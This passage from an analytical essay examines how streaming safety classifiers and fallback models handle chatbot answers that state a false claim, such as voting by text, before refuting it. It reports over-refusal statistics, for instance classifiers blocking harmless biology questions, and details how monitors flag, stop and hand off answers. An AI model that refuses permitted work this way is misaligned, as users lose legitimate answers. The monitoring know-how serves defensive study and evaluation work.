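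For misconceptions, the equivalent would be pairs of answers to the same question that open with the same false claim, where only one answer goes on to refute it. Lenin and colleagues' labels would conflict on such a pair, because the claim would be labeled safe in one answer and unsafe in the other. A forecasting target avoids this conflict by giving the shared opening the same intermediate score in both answers, with the scores diverging once the texts differ.

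### FreoStream's check on flagged text

StreamGuard compresses its forecast into one number. Wang and colleagues' FreoStream writes the forecast out, but only for text that a streaming classifier has already flagged:

1. A small streaming classifier, based on the 0.6B Qwen3Guard-Stream, judges every token.
2. When it flags one, a verifier reads the question and the text so far and writes a short summary of what will probably come next. The verifier is a copy of the same model with extra trained weights for reasoning.
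3. The verifier reasons about the text and the predicted ending together, and gives its own verdict.
4. The answer stops only if the verifier also finds it unsafe. Otherwise the model carries on writing.

In the voting answer, the classifier might flag the claim at token 10. If the verifier then predicted that the answer would call the claim false and explain the legal ways to vote, the answer would continue. An operator could also read the stored predictions afterwards to find out why a refutation was stopped, which a score alone would not show.

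Wang and colleagues measured the over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable but sensitive exchanges that end in a refusal or a block. They used answers from two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to four sets of sensitive but harmless questions, and removed the answers in which the model itself refused. GPT-5 then judged what was left after filtering.

| System | Over-refusal, GPT-4o answers | Over-refusal, DeepSeek-R1 answers |
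|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 28.37% | 19.38% |
| FreoStream without the verifier | 28.71% | 20.87% |
| FreoStream | 7.20% | 9.37% |

The verifier accounts for the whole improvement. Successful attacks also fell by about a quarter with both models, but that drop came from a separate change to how Wang and colleagues trained the streaming classifier. The verifier can only release text, so it cannot catch attacks that the classifier missed. It could easily have let more attacks through, but with GPT-4o's answers, adding it raised the attack success rate by only about half a percentage point.

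OR-Bench-Hard-1K, one of the four question sets, comes from the same benchmark as many of the training examples, and the improvement there was especially large. On the other three sets, the average for GPT-4o's answers still fell from about 21 percent to 6 percent, so the result does not depend on that overlap.

The size of the improvement for larger classifiers is less certain. In their main comparisons, Wang and colleagues report that the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream has an average over-refusal rate of 11.41 percent on GPT-4o's answers and 11.27 percent on DeepSeek-R1's. In a later comparison of larger classifiers, they report a rate of 16.73 percent for the same model without FreoStream and 6.92 percent with it. They do not explain why the later baseline is higher. The rate with FreoStream is lower than all three baselines, but the reduction could be anywhere from about four to ten points.

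These results are the best evidence that predicting an answer's ending can correct a streaming classifier when it flags acceptable answers. Applying them to misconceptions requires a further inference, because a sensitive answer can be acceptable for reasons unrelated to its ending. In Wang and colleagues' case study, the streaming classifier flags an outline of a hypothetical fraud written for teaching. The verifier releases it because of the educational framing, which was already in the request. Much of the verifier's benefit may come from more careful analysis of the existing text, and the tests do not separate this from the effect of the prediction.

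The training data also leaves out some of the hardest cases. To build it, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o predict how each flagged answer would continue, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the prediction with the real continuation. They dropped examples where the two did not match well. This gives the verifier accurate predictions to learn from, but it removes answers that take an unexpected turn. If GPT-4o predicted that an answer would endorse a false claim and the answer refuted it instead, they probably dropped the example.

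### Whose endings the forecast predicts

StreamGuard's targets describe how Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 would finish an answer, but a service may be running a very different model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that current models refuted false election claims at high rates in English, so forecasts based on older models may well underestimate how often a current model will refute a false claim. They may overestimate it for a weak model that often makes things up.

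The choice of models that write the continuations affects the results. When Kavumba and colleagues took all the continuations from the 8B Llama 3, StreamGuard stopped 93.8 percent of harmful answers on time and flagged 5.2 percent of safe XSTest answers. With the 7B Qwen2.5 alone, the figures were 85.9 and 4.4 percent. Suppose, in the voting example, that the Llama models endorsed the claim in four of their eight continuations and the Qwen models in none. The average over all 16 would still be 0.275, but the Llama models alone would give 0.5 and the Qwen models alone 0.05. Averaging across all the models hides this disagreement and does not show which of them resembles the model in use.

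One fix is to sample continuations from the model that the service runs, which the formula allows. The developer would have to repeat the sampling after each major model update. This would not remove the mistakes of the judge, Qwen3Guard, because StreamGuard learns to predict its verdicts. If Qwen3Guard wrongly flags finished refutations of a certain kind, StreamGuard will learn to stop them early.

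Another option is to read the internal states of the model that is writing the answer, which may contain information about where it is heading. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that does this with three scores at each token:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

The hazard score $f_t$ rises when harmful text is likely to begin soon, and the support score $c_t$ rises when the answer looks safe or is calming a situation. The last term, $r_t$, measures drift towards the unsafe answers that other models have given to similar prompts. The weights are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The monitor flags the answer when a running average of $g_t$ passes a threshold.

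The support score is relevant to refutations because it lets evidence of a correction make the filter less likely to flag an answer. On a test set of harmful advice, the hazard score alone ranked a random unsafe answer above a random safe one 69 percent of the time. Adding the support score raised this to 84 percent, but the gain was less than two points on a set of unsafe conversations. The training examples for the support score were safe or supportive answers, not corrections of false claims, so a developer would need to add refutations for the score to detect them.

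*AERIC* also includes a test that shows how hard it is to tell a forecast from a reaction to the prompt. The monitor raised a flag within 64 tokens for 64 percent of 320 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, and within eight tokens for 58 percent. Eight tokens is about six words, so most of these flags probably depend more on the request than on the answer. The measure also counts a flag as a success whether the model was about to comply or refuse.

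### When the expected refutation does not come

A forecast of 0.275 at token 10 means that about one answer in four will endorse the claim, and StreamGuard lets the claim through in those cases too. It can still stop those answers as more text arrives. If the answer goes on to name a service called "Vote by Text", as Llama 2's did, perhaps 14 of 16 continuations would endorse the claim, and the score would rise to about 0.84. StreamGuard would then stop the answer, but the false claim and the invented name would already be on the user's screen. Forecasting therefore works better with a short buffer, or with a replacement message that states the correct rule.

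This approach can also handle an error that no later sentence repeats, as in the earlier answer that makes the false claim and then gives correct opening hours. The judge that scores the sampled continuations takes the whole answer as input, including its first sentence. If most continuations stay on opening hours, a correction is becoming less likely, so the score rises. For this to work, the judge has to be able to identify the claim as false, and the training data has to include such answers.

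FreoStream has a different timing problem. Its verifier runs while the main model keeps writing, and may generate up to 1,024 tokens per check. Suppose the verifier needs 150 tokens and generates 200 a second. The check then takes 0.75 seconds, during which the main model writes about 37 more tokens. A check that starts at token 10 ends around token 47, when the refutation the verifier was trying to predict has already been on the screen for over 0.3 seconds.

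Adding the new text before the final verdict would fix this with almost no overhead. The service would start the check at token 10 and, if the verifier found the answer unsafe, would also check what the model had written since then. The prediction would matter only if the refutation had still not appeared. Wang and colleagues do not test such a rule.

If the verifier used all 1,024 tokens, the check would take about 5 seconds, but the voting answer is complete after 2.4. A service that kept showing text during the check could only withdraw the answer after displaying all of it. Pausing the display avoids this, and it delays only answers that the classifier has flagged, typically by 0.75 seconds. The pause is clearly worth it for weapon instructions, because the 37 tokens shown during a typical check would be about 28 words of usable detail. Showing the text is easier to defend for a claim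 about voting, because those 28 words may well contain the correction.

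## Letting another model finish the answer

Once a user has read a false claim, stopping the answer leaves the claim unrefuted, and deleting the text may not make the user forget it. With a fallback continuation, a second model continues the answer and can refute the claim about voting by adding that no US state allows voting by text, which a classifier usually can't do. This would also help with Llama 2's error, where the first model produced no refutation.

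Handing the answer to a second model does less harm than stopping it if the second model refutes the claim it inherits often enough. With the invented values from the earlier calculation (a bare claim does harm 1, a full error 2 and a refuted claim 0.2), it must do so at least 56 percent of the time. Suppose the second model refutes the claim 80 percent of the time, and the first would have done so 90 percent of the time. The average harm is then 1 if the service stops the answer, 0.56 if it hands the answer over and 0.38 if it does nothing. Handing over avoids much of the harm of a wrong stop, but doing nothing is less harmful still unless the second model refutes more claims than the first.

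### A refusal without a fallback

Anthropic offers fallback continuations to developers who build on its recent models. The published categories for its classifiers cover cyberattacks, biology and other misuse, but not misconceptions. Applying the system to the voting answer therefore requires imagining that one of these classifiers enforces a rule about voting and stops the answer at token 10.

If the developer has not set up a fallback, Anthropic returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so monitoring software that only looks for errors will miss it. The response has fields for the category of the violation and a short explanation, but both can be empty. In Anthropic's example, the explanation is only that the request could enable cyber harm. An equivalent for the voting answer would name a policy area but would not explain the law on voting. The 2025 version of Anthropic's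 guide states that "no additional refusal message is included", and the application still has to write its own message to the user.

The application has already received the ten tokens of the claim when the refusal arrives. Anthropic tells developers to treat such text as incomplete and discard it. Doing so withdraws the claim, which would otherwise stay on the screen alone, but the user doesn't see the refutation in either case.

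The developer must then reset the conversation by removing or rephrasing the turn that caused the refusal, or by clearing the history. Anthropic warns that the model will otherwise keep refusing. Its sample code clears the whole history, including the claim.

Anthropic charges for the input and for any text it streamed before the stop. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, the voting claim costs a twentieth of a cent. Anthropic doesn't charge for refusals before any output in the cyber and general harms categories. It does charge for them in the other three categories, where it measures few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

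### Where the second model starts

Developers have to request a fallback each time they call the model. They can let Anthropic choose the second model or name up to three models themselves, which Anthropic tries in order. The second model receives different input depending on whether the application streams.

When the classifier stops a stream midway, the text already sent stays in the answer. As Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, "Nothing streamed is ever discarded." Anthropic inserts a marker that records which model stopped, which one takes over and why, and the second model continues from the partial text. The switch needn't cause a visible pause, because the user may still be reading the claim. But the application should avoid showing the marker as a paragraph break, because that would separate the claim from an attribution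 that follows it.

If the application doesn't stream, Anthropic drops the partial text and the second model answers the question from the beginning. The second model also starts from the beginning if the application streams but the classifier acts before any output, although the user then has to wait for the failed attempt as well.

| When the first model stops | What the second model works from | What happens to the refutation |
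|---|---|---|
| Before any output | The question | It survives if the second model answers correctly |
| At token 10, streaming | The question and the bare claim | It survives only if the second model contradicts the text it inherited |
| At token 20, streaming | The question, the claim and the attribution | It probably survives, because the text already attributes the claim to a post |
| At token 10 or 20, not streaming | The question | It survives if the second model answers correctly, and the user never sees the first attempt |
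| At token 10, streaming, but no second model completes the answer | Nothing, or the bare claim | It is lost, and the claim stays unless the application removes it |

The outcome in the last row has several causes. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands when Anthropic chooses the fallback automatically. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are one such category, and Anthropic would have to decide whether false claims were another. If the second model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly. If every model in the chain declines, the application receives the last model's refusal.

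Developers who write their own retry can choose where the second model starts. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a token, valid for five minutes, that comes with most refusals. The token mainly refunds the extra cost of loading the conversation into another model. If the first model was stopped midway through its answer, the token can also let the developer append the partial answer and have the second model continue from it. Bricken and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 normally doesn't allow this. The developer can usually resend the original request unchanged to get a fresh answer instead, which is the only option for requests that force a particular output format.

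For the voting answer, starting over looks better if the application can replace the text on the screen. The user then gets a complete answer in place of the claim, which is much more useful than a generic apology. If the claim can't be removed, as with speech, continuing the answer is the only way to attach a correction to it.

Anthropic's own apps switch models by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes this as running the blocked request again on a less capable model, notifying the user and labeling the answer. This wording suggests that the second model starts the answer over instead of continuing it. The apps' classifiers also check web pages and files that the model reads, so under a rule against false claims, a fact-checking article that quotes a myth could trigger a switch before the model had written anything.

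### After the switch

Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over. This "sticky routing" lasts about an hour and avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably stop again. If the classifier stopped the voting answer by mistake, a less capable model could end up answering the user's next questions about registration and polling places.

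The conversation remains usable. Anthropic tells developers to send the text from both models back with the next question, so the history contains the claim and any refutation. A user who asks "What was that about voting by text?" can get a sensible reply, unlike after a reset.

If the second model failed to refute the claim, the same history could spread the error. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model answer a series of questions about a passage and another answer the last question. The second model could still read the passage, but it sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead of going back to the text. In the worst of the 72 model pairs, the last answer scored 4.5 points out of 100 lower than when the second model worked alone. Other pairs improved by up to 4 points. These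 are small effects on reading comprehension, but an uncorrected claim about voting is a similar inherited error, and there may be no passage to check it against.

### Whether the second model will refute the claim

The first model may have planned the refutation in its written reasoning before it started the answer. Anthropic passes on only the visible text, so the second model has to infer from the question and ten tokens of the answer that the sentence states a myth. This is easy if the user asked "Is this post about voting by text true?" but hard if the user asked "How can I vote?", because that question contains almost no hint that the answer will begin with a myth.

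The second model also finds the false claim in its own answer, which makes a correction less likely. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's partial answer and compared how often the model still reached the right result:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

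Across 14 open models that do not write out reasoning first, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer began with the same statement, it stopped there. For Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, the blind spot was 41.4 percent. If a model with that blind spot corrected the voting claim 90 percent of the time when a user made it, it would correct the claim about 53 percent of the time when finishing an answer that already contained it, just short of the 56 percent needed.

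That estimate applies a result about mostly mathematical errors to misconceptions, and newer models may well do better. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data with hardly any examples of self-correction, whereas data from reasoning models has many. The voting answer also stops mid-sentence, so a model could still add "according to a post that is false". Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a model that refutes users' false claims will also refute one in its own unfinished answer.

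Inserting a sentence such as "However, that claim needs checking" before the second model starts might help. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89 percent. Anthropic's system has no obvious place for such a sentence. A developer who names the fallback models can change settings such as the length limit, but not the instructions, and a retry that uses the token must repeat the original instructions exactly. The developer would therefore have to include a rule such as "if the answer so far contains a false claim, say so" in the first request.

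An experiment with a system for smartwatches and similar devices shows that explicit instructions can get one model to finish an answer that another started. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model small enough to run on such a device to write the first few words of an answer, and a large model to write the rest. They warn that without special instructions, the large model would reply to the opening as if it were a complete message, so they told it to continue the sentence and to correct the opening if it was wrong.

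The large model corrected 3.7 percent of four-word openings, 8.4 percent of eight-word openings (the length of the voting claim) and 16.4 percent of sixteen-word ones. These figures exclude errors the large model failed to correct, so they don't measure how reliable the method is. Fifteen participants compared eight-word handovers with answers the large model wrote alone. They preferred the joint answer in 28 percent of comparisons and the single-model answer in 23 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. Switching models mid-sentence evidently doesn't have to spoil an answer, at least when a much stronger model takes over.

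Participants also ranked three ways of recovering from a bad opening. They liked a smooth change of direction best and a sentence starting with "Correction:" least. For a claim about voting, the explicit correction is probably the right choice, because a smooth change of direction may never state that the claim was false. Cheng and colleagues also recommend the explicit version when accuracy matters most.

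### A less capable model

Anthropic's fallbacks go from a stronger model to a weaker one. For example, biology questions go from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is very likely true for an ordinary biology question, but it doesn't show how well Opus finishes a sentence that another model started.

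Nobody seems to have published measurements of how good continued text answers are, or how often they correct a false claim. The nearest figures come from long computer tasks in which the model changed partway through. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's scores as 88.0 for Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards), 84.3 for Fable 5 with fallbacks to Opus 4.8, and 82.7 for Opus 4.8 alone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that on another test, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. These were different tasks, so some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty.

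Coding experiments give better evidence on whether a weaker model should see the stronger one's unfinished work. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through 500 programming tasks. They always kept the edited files, but either passed on or dropped the record of how the first model had worked. When a weaker Claude model took over with the full record, it kept 50 percent of the stronger model's advantage, compared with 28 percent without it. For a pair of GPT models, the figures were 79 and 53 percent. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, dropping the record gave better results.

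This favours continuing over starting again when the first model has done useful work, for example in a long answer that reaches a myth only in its last paragraph. It hardly applies to the voting answer at token 10, where the second model would have only a false sentence to continue from. The records that Ganz and colleagues passed on also contained far more than the visible text that Anthropic provides.

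### The second model's classifier

The second model runs under its own safety checks, which may stop the answer again. Anthropic sets each model's checks according to what that model can do. This makes sense for malware, because a weaker model gives an attacker less help, so its classifier can let more through. But a false claim about voting misleads the reader just as much if a weaker model writes it, and a weaker model is probably more likely to get the law wrong. There would therefore be no reason to loosen a rule against false claims for the second model.

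If the second classifier applied the same rule to the combined text, it would detect the false claim again and could stop the answer within a token or two, and adding a third model would not help. At the handover, the rule would have to change from checking whether the text contains a false claim to checking whether the new text has corrected it, with a limit of perhaps 30 tokens for the correction to arrive. The service could hold those tokens in a buffer while the user is still reading the claim, and add a standard warning if no correction came.

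With a rule like that, the service would not need a weaker model. It could instruct the first model to continue and correct the claim, and that model is more likely than a weaker one to know the law. Anthropic changes models because the stronger model's abilities are the source of the danger, but those abilities don't cause the problem when an answer contains a false sentence about voting.

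## How often answers that refute a false claim are stopped

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often filters stop answers that state a false claim before refuting it. To do so, researchers would need to run a classifier on every prefix of a large set of these answers and count how many it stopped. They have run classifiers on prefixes of answers about harmful content in general, and misinformation detectors only on finished refutations. Any estimate has to combine these results, and the range is wide.

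Studies of how chatbots handle misconceptions usually leave the filter out. For example, *MedRedFlag* (2026) takes patients' questions that rest on false assumptions and uses GPT-5 to judge whether a model's answer addresses each assumption. An answer gets the same score whether the correction comes in its first sentence or its last.

Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) come closest to a direct measurement in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*. They tried to get three chat models to endorse false health claims, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, judge the 981 finished answers. A manual check found that the judge had wrongly classed 18 answers as misinformation. All 18 repeated or referred to the false claim before rejecting it.

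Hussain and colleagues report the 18 wrong flags as an error rate of 1.8 percent, calculated over all 981 answers. The judge classed about 830 of those answers as misinformation, leaving only about 155 to 175 acceptable ones, so the false-positive rate was 10 to 12 percent. The rate was probably higher for myth-first answers alone, since some of the acceptable answers presumably took another form.

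Seven of the 18 also hedged, with phrases such as "requires careful consideration", so a human reader might have hesitated over them too. In a trial on 20 answers, the judge tended to count a single agreeing statement as endorsing misinformation, while the human annotator required full endorsement. The judge's standard is close to Llama Guard's elections rule, which, read literally, covers any answer that contains a false claim.

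These verdicts were on finished text. A streaming classifier that checks every prefix also checks the complete answer, so if one flag is enough to stop an answer, the classifier's false-positive rate can't be lower than it would be if it checked only finished answers.

### Why repeated checks raise the rate

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags an acceptable prefix with probability $p$, and it checks $n$ prefixes. If its errors are independent, it gets every prefix right with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one wrong flag is

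$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1.2 percent for 12 checks, 11 percent for 120 and 39 percent for 500. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly defines false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe text.

In practice, longer safe answers also seem more likely to be wrongly flagged. *TRACE* (2026) compares a new streaming detector with Kelp, the small module that reads a model's hidden states. On one test set, most of each detector's false positives came from the longest fifth of the safe answers.

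But the errors aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. Some errors come from the prompt, which is the same at every check. In an intermediate version of Lenin and colleagues' classifier, 37.4 percent of false positives came within the first three tokens of the answer. At the first token, the average score was already 0.59 for the safe answers it later flagged, compared with 0.24 for other safe answers. Errors of this type happen by token 3, so another hundred checks add little to the risk.

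Errors on a quoted myth depend on each other for a different reason. The claim stays uncorrected from one token to the next, so the flags come in a run that lasts until the attribution or the refutation. Suppose every affected answer has one run of $L$ wrong flags. An answer has $np$ wrong flags on average, so the share of answers with any wrong flag is

$$\frac{np}{L}$$

With $p$ at 0.1 percent, 120 tokens and runs of ten, this is 1.2 percent, not the 11 percent that independence would give.

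A classifier that checks every ten tokens stops the same 1.2 percent of answers, because a run of ten flagged tokens always includes one of the checks at tokens 10, 20, 30 and so on. Checking less often removes isolated errors, but not those that occur when a false claim stands uncorrected for ten tokens.

Dependence between errors also matters for setting thresholds. An operator who assumed independence and wanted wrong stops in at most 1 percent of 120-token answers would allow an error rate of about 0.008 percent per check, using the Šidák correction, a standard formula for repeated tests. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) calls this correction too conservative for highly correlated tests. If errors came in runs of ten, the operator could allow a rate about ten times higher, 0.083 percent, and would miss fewer violations. Counting wrong stops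 over whole answers avoids the problem because it requires no assumption about how the errors are related.

A classifier's average error rates can look excellent even if it stops every answer that states a myth before refuting it. If 1.2 percent of acceptable answers open with a myth and leave it unrefuted for ten tokens, and a classifier stops all of them but makes no other mistakes, its error rate per prefix would be 0.1 percent and its streaming false-positive rate would be 1.2 percent.

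Debouncing, which requires several flags in a row, can make this worse. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) notes that it suppresses isolated flags, so the threshold can be lowered without more false alarms overall. But a lower threshold makes flags on the voting claim more likely, and debouncing is less likely to suppress those because they already come in a row.

### Using a claim and mentioning it

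Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Similarly, "The claim that you can vote by text message is false" mentions a claim to reject it. A classifier that reacts mainly to the words will treat that sentence the same as "You can vote by text message", which asserts the claim.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this on 1,826 pairs of texts, in which one text spreads hate speech or misinformation and the other argues against it. The misinformation came from social media, and the replies to it came partly from social media and partly from people recruited to write them. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.4 words.

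Gligorić and colleagues asked the models to decide whether a text used or mentioned the problematic language and, in a separate filtering task, whether the text was hate speech or misinformation. The table gives results for the filtering task.

| Model | Refutations flagged as misinformation | Misinformation missed | Replies flagged as hate speech | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa fake-news detector | 97.9% | 5.1% | not tested | not tested |
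| Perspective, toxicity score | not tested | not tested | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, instruct version | 26.1% | 19.4% | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5, chat version | 22.1% | 13.9% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The fake-news detector flagged 97.9 percent of refutations and 94.9 percent of actual misinformation, so it was evidently reacting to the topic. GPT-4 did much better but still flagged one refutation in ten. That is close to the 10 to 12 percent implied by Hussain and colleagues' count, although the models and texts were different.

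In the other task, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 23.4 percent of the refutations of misinformation. This confusion seems to affect filtering. Across both subjects, GPT-4 flagged 15.8 percent of the replies in which it had confused the two, compared with 4.5 percent of the others. The confusion may not cause all of the difference, since a reply that is hard to understand could lead to both mistakes.

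Refutations that contained terms such as "mRNA" and "gene therapy" were more likely to be wrongly flagged, while those with blunt words such as "fake", "lies" and "false" were less likely to be. "The post is false" should therefore do better than a polite sentence about what the evidence suggests. GPT-4 flagged 25 percent of refutations that contained quotation marks and 9.8 percent of those that didn't, although a human reader would take the marks as a sign that the writer doesn't endorse the quoted words. Judging by the percentages, only about 20 refutations had quotation marks, so this difference could easily be noise.

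Explaining the distinction to the model helped. Gligorić and colleagues tried three additions to GPT-4's prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Refutations flagged | Misinformation caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| A definition, and a rule that mentioning is not endorsing | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Worked examples | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Definition, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 4.2% | 89.6% |

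For hate speech, the full version cut wrong flags from 8.9 to 1.6 percent. It requires the model to write out its reasoning before each verdict, which is too slow at every token. A system like FreoStream could use it, because it sends only flagged text to a slower verifier.

### From finished refutations to unfinished ones

A streaming classifier has a harder task than GPT-4 had, because the words that mark a mention may not have arrived yet. Even a classifier that could perfectly distinguish use from mention in a complete answer would flag the voting answer at token 10, unless it accounted for what might follow.

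For a classifier that judges only the text so far, the rate of wrong stops on bare claims should therefore be about as high as its success rate on real misinformation. GPT-4 caught 92 percent of the misinformation and flagged 10 percent of the finished refutations. Suppose both figures carried over to chatbot answers, and a share $b$ of refutations opened with the bare claim. The share of refutations stopped would be roughly

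$$0.92\,b + 0.10\,(1-b)$$

This is 14 percent if $b$ is 5 percent, and 51 percent if $b$ is 50 percent. The calculation applies results for social media posts to answers. A ten-token claim gives a classifier less text than a whole post, so 92 percent may be too high. The 10 percent may be too low because it leaves out errors on unfinished text.

This also means that a better detector of false claims will stop more myth-first answers if it acts on the claim alone. A weak one may let them through only because it fails to detect that the claim is false. *Safety-Flag* (2026) shows how a low false-alarm rate can make a classifier look better than it is. The four dedicated safety classifiers it covers raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models did, but one of them, Llama Guard 3, missed 34.5 percent of harmful items. Those items were harmful content in general, not false claims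 about voting.

### What the standard tests can stand in for

Nobody seems to have repeated Gligorić and colleagues' test on the safety classifiers of 2026. Newer models probably do better on the same posts, but the confusion persists. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) told models to treat a text as unsafe only if it explicitly provides usable steps for something harmful. Some models still blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure.

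Developers more often measure false positives with XSTest or OR-Bench, which contain harmless questions that a cautious filter might block. The version of XSTest used for output classifiers has 446 answers to such questions, 17.5 percent of them unsafe. StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flag about 4 to 7 percent of the safe answers. Developers have to generate answers to OR-Bench's questions before testing an output classifier, as Wang and colleagues did for FreoStream.

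Many errors on sensitive-sounding text come from single words. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of "coke" for the drink and "shoot" for photography. A classifier can learn to handle such words and still stop the voting answer, because the voting claim is false when read on its own.

XSTest and OR-Bench are therefore better stand-ins for fact-first answers than for myth-first ones. "No US state lets you vote by text message" resembles a violation but isn't one, however much of it the filter has read, and the same is true of a safe answer about killing the lights. A low false-positive rate on these tests is a reason to expect fact-first answers to get through, but it is weak evidence about myth-first ones.

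Rates also vary too much between tests for any one to serve as a general figure. With the same stopping rule, Lenin and colleagues' released classifier flagged none of the safe answers in one test set and 27 percent in another. On ordinary harmless questions, *SingProbe Technical Report* gives average rates of 0.01 and 0.04 percent for its streaming classifier on two models, about the same as the best versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream. But Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal rates of 11 to 28 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream on answers to sensitive questions, depending on the classifier's size and the answers tested.

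Some apparent errors are not the result of a model misjudging an answer. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate model and attributed 19.4 percent to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1 percent to differences in policy, with some overlap. Policy differences would probably matter even more for refutations, because reasonable annotators could disagree about whether a rule against "containing" false information covers a refutation.

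### How often Claude Fable 5's classifiers fire

Most public evidence from a product in everyday use concerns Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers target areas such as cyberattacks and biology, not misconceptions, so this evidence can only show how a working filter handles harmless text that resembles what it is meant to block.

When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. This is a total trigger rate, which counts correct and incorrect triggers together. An invented example shows how little it reveals about false positives. Out of 1,000 sessions, 50 concern biology, and 45 of those are harmless. The classifier fires on 36 of the harmless biology sessions and four of the five harmful ones:

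- The total trigger rate is 4 percent (40 of 1,000).
- The false-positive rate is 3.6 percent over all acceptable sessions (36 of 995).
- The false-positive rate on harmless biology sessions is 80 percent (36 of 45).
- The share of triggers that are wrong is 90 percent (36 of 40).

A user with a biology question cares about the 80 percent. Similarly, the relevant figure for refutations is the share that a filter stops, which can't be worked out from a low rate of stops across all traffic.

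The classifiers have also changed since the launch. Fable 5 was unavailable for a time, and on 1 July Montti reported that it had returned with a new classifier that might cause false positives (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, 2026). In August, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

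If the updated classifier still triggers on everything it should, at least 85 percent of the earlier biology fallbacks involved content that Anthropic now allows. This figure is a share of triggers, not a false-positive rate. Most of those triggers were probably not classifier mistakes, because Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including very likely harmless ones as a safety margin.

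To narrow the rule, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written list of what to block and allow, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses. An operator with a rule against false claims could write an exception for refutations in the same way and train on examples that state the myth first. The exception would apply only once the text showed signs of being a refutation, unless the classifier learned to predict one.

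Independent testers found much higher rates in particular subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, to Fable 5:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
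| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall figure of 36 percent depends on the choice of subjects and includes virology questions that the tester expected the classifier to flag. The results for single subjects are more informative, even with only 15 questions each. One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Blocking all 15 biology questions fits the broad rule used at launch better than the revised rule.

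The prompt told the model to reply with only a letter, so there was almost no answer to interrupt, and the classifier was in effect blocking requests. Whether an answer states the fact or the myth first makes no difference to such a block. Under the launch rule, a question about whether mRNA vaccines change human DNA would probably have triggered the classifier before Fable 5 wrote anything.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from larger evaluations. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in one broad index, most of them science questions. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.2 percent with fallbacks and 55.6 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Only refused questions are scored differently, so the classifiers must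 have blocked at least 37.6 percent of the questions.

The near-total refusals in cybersecurity seem to conflict with the 0 of 15 for computer security. The MMLU questions test concepts, and Vals AI's may have involved more practical work, which would explain the difference. The classifiers may also have changed between the tests.
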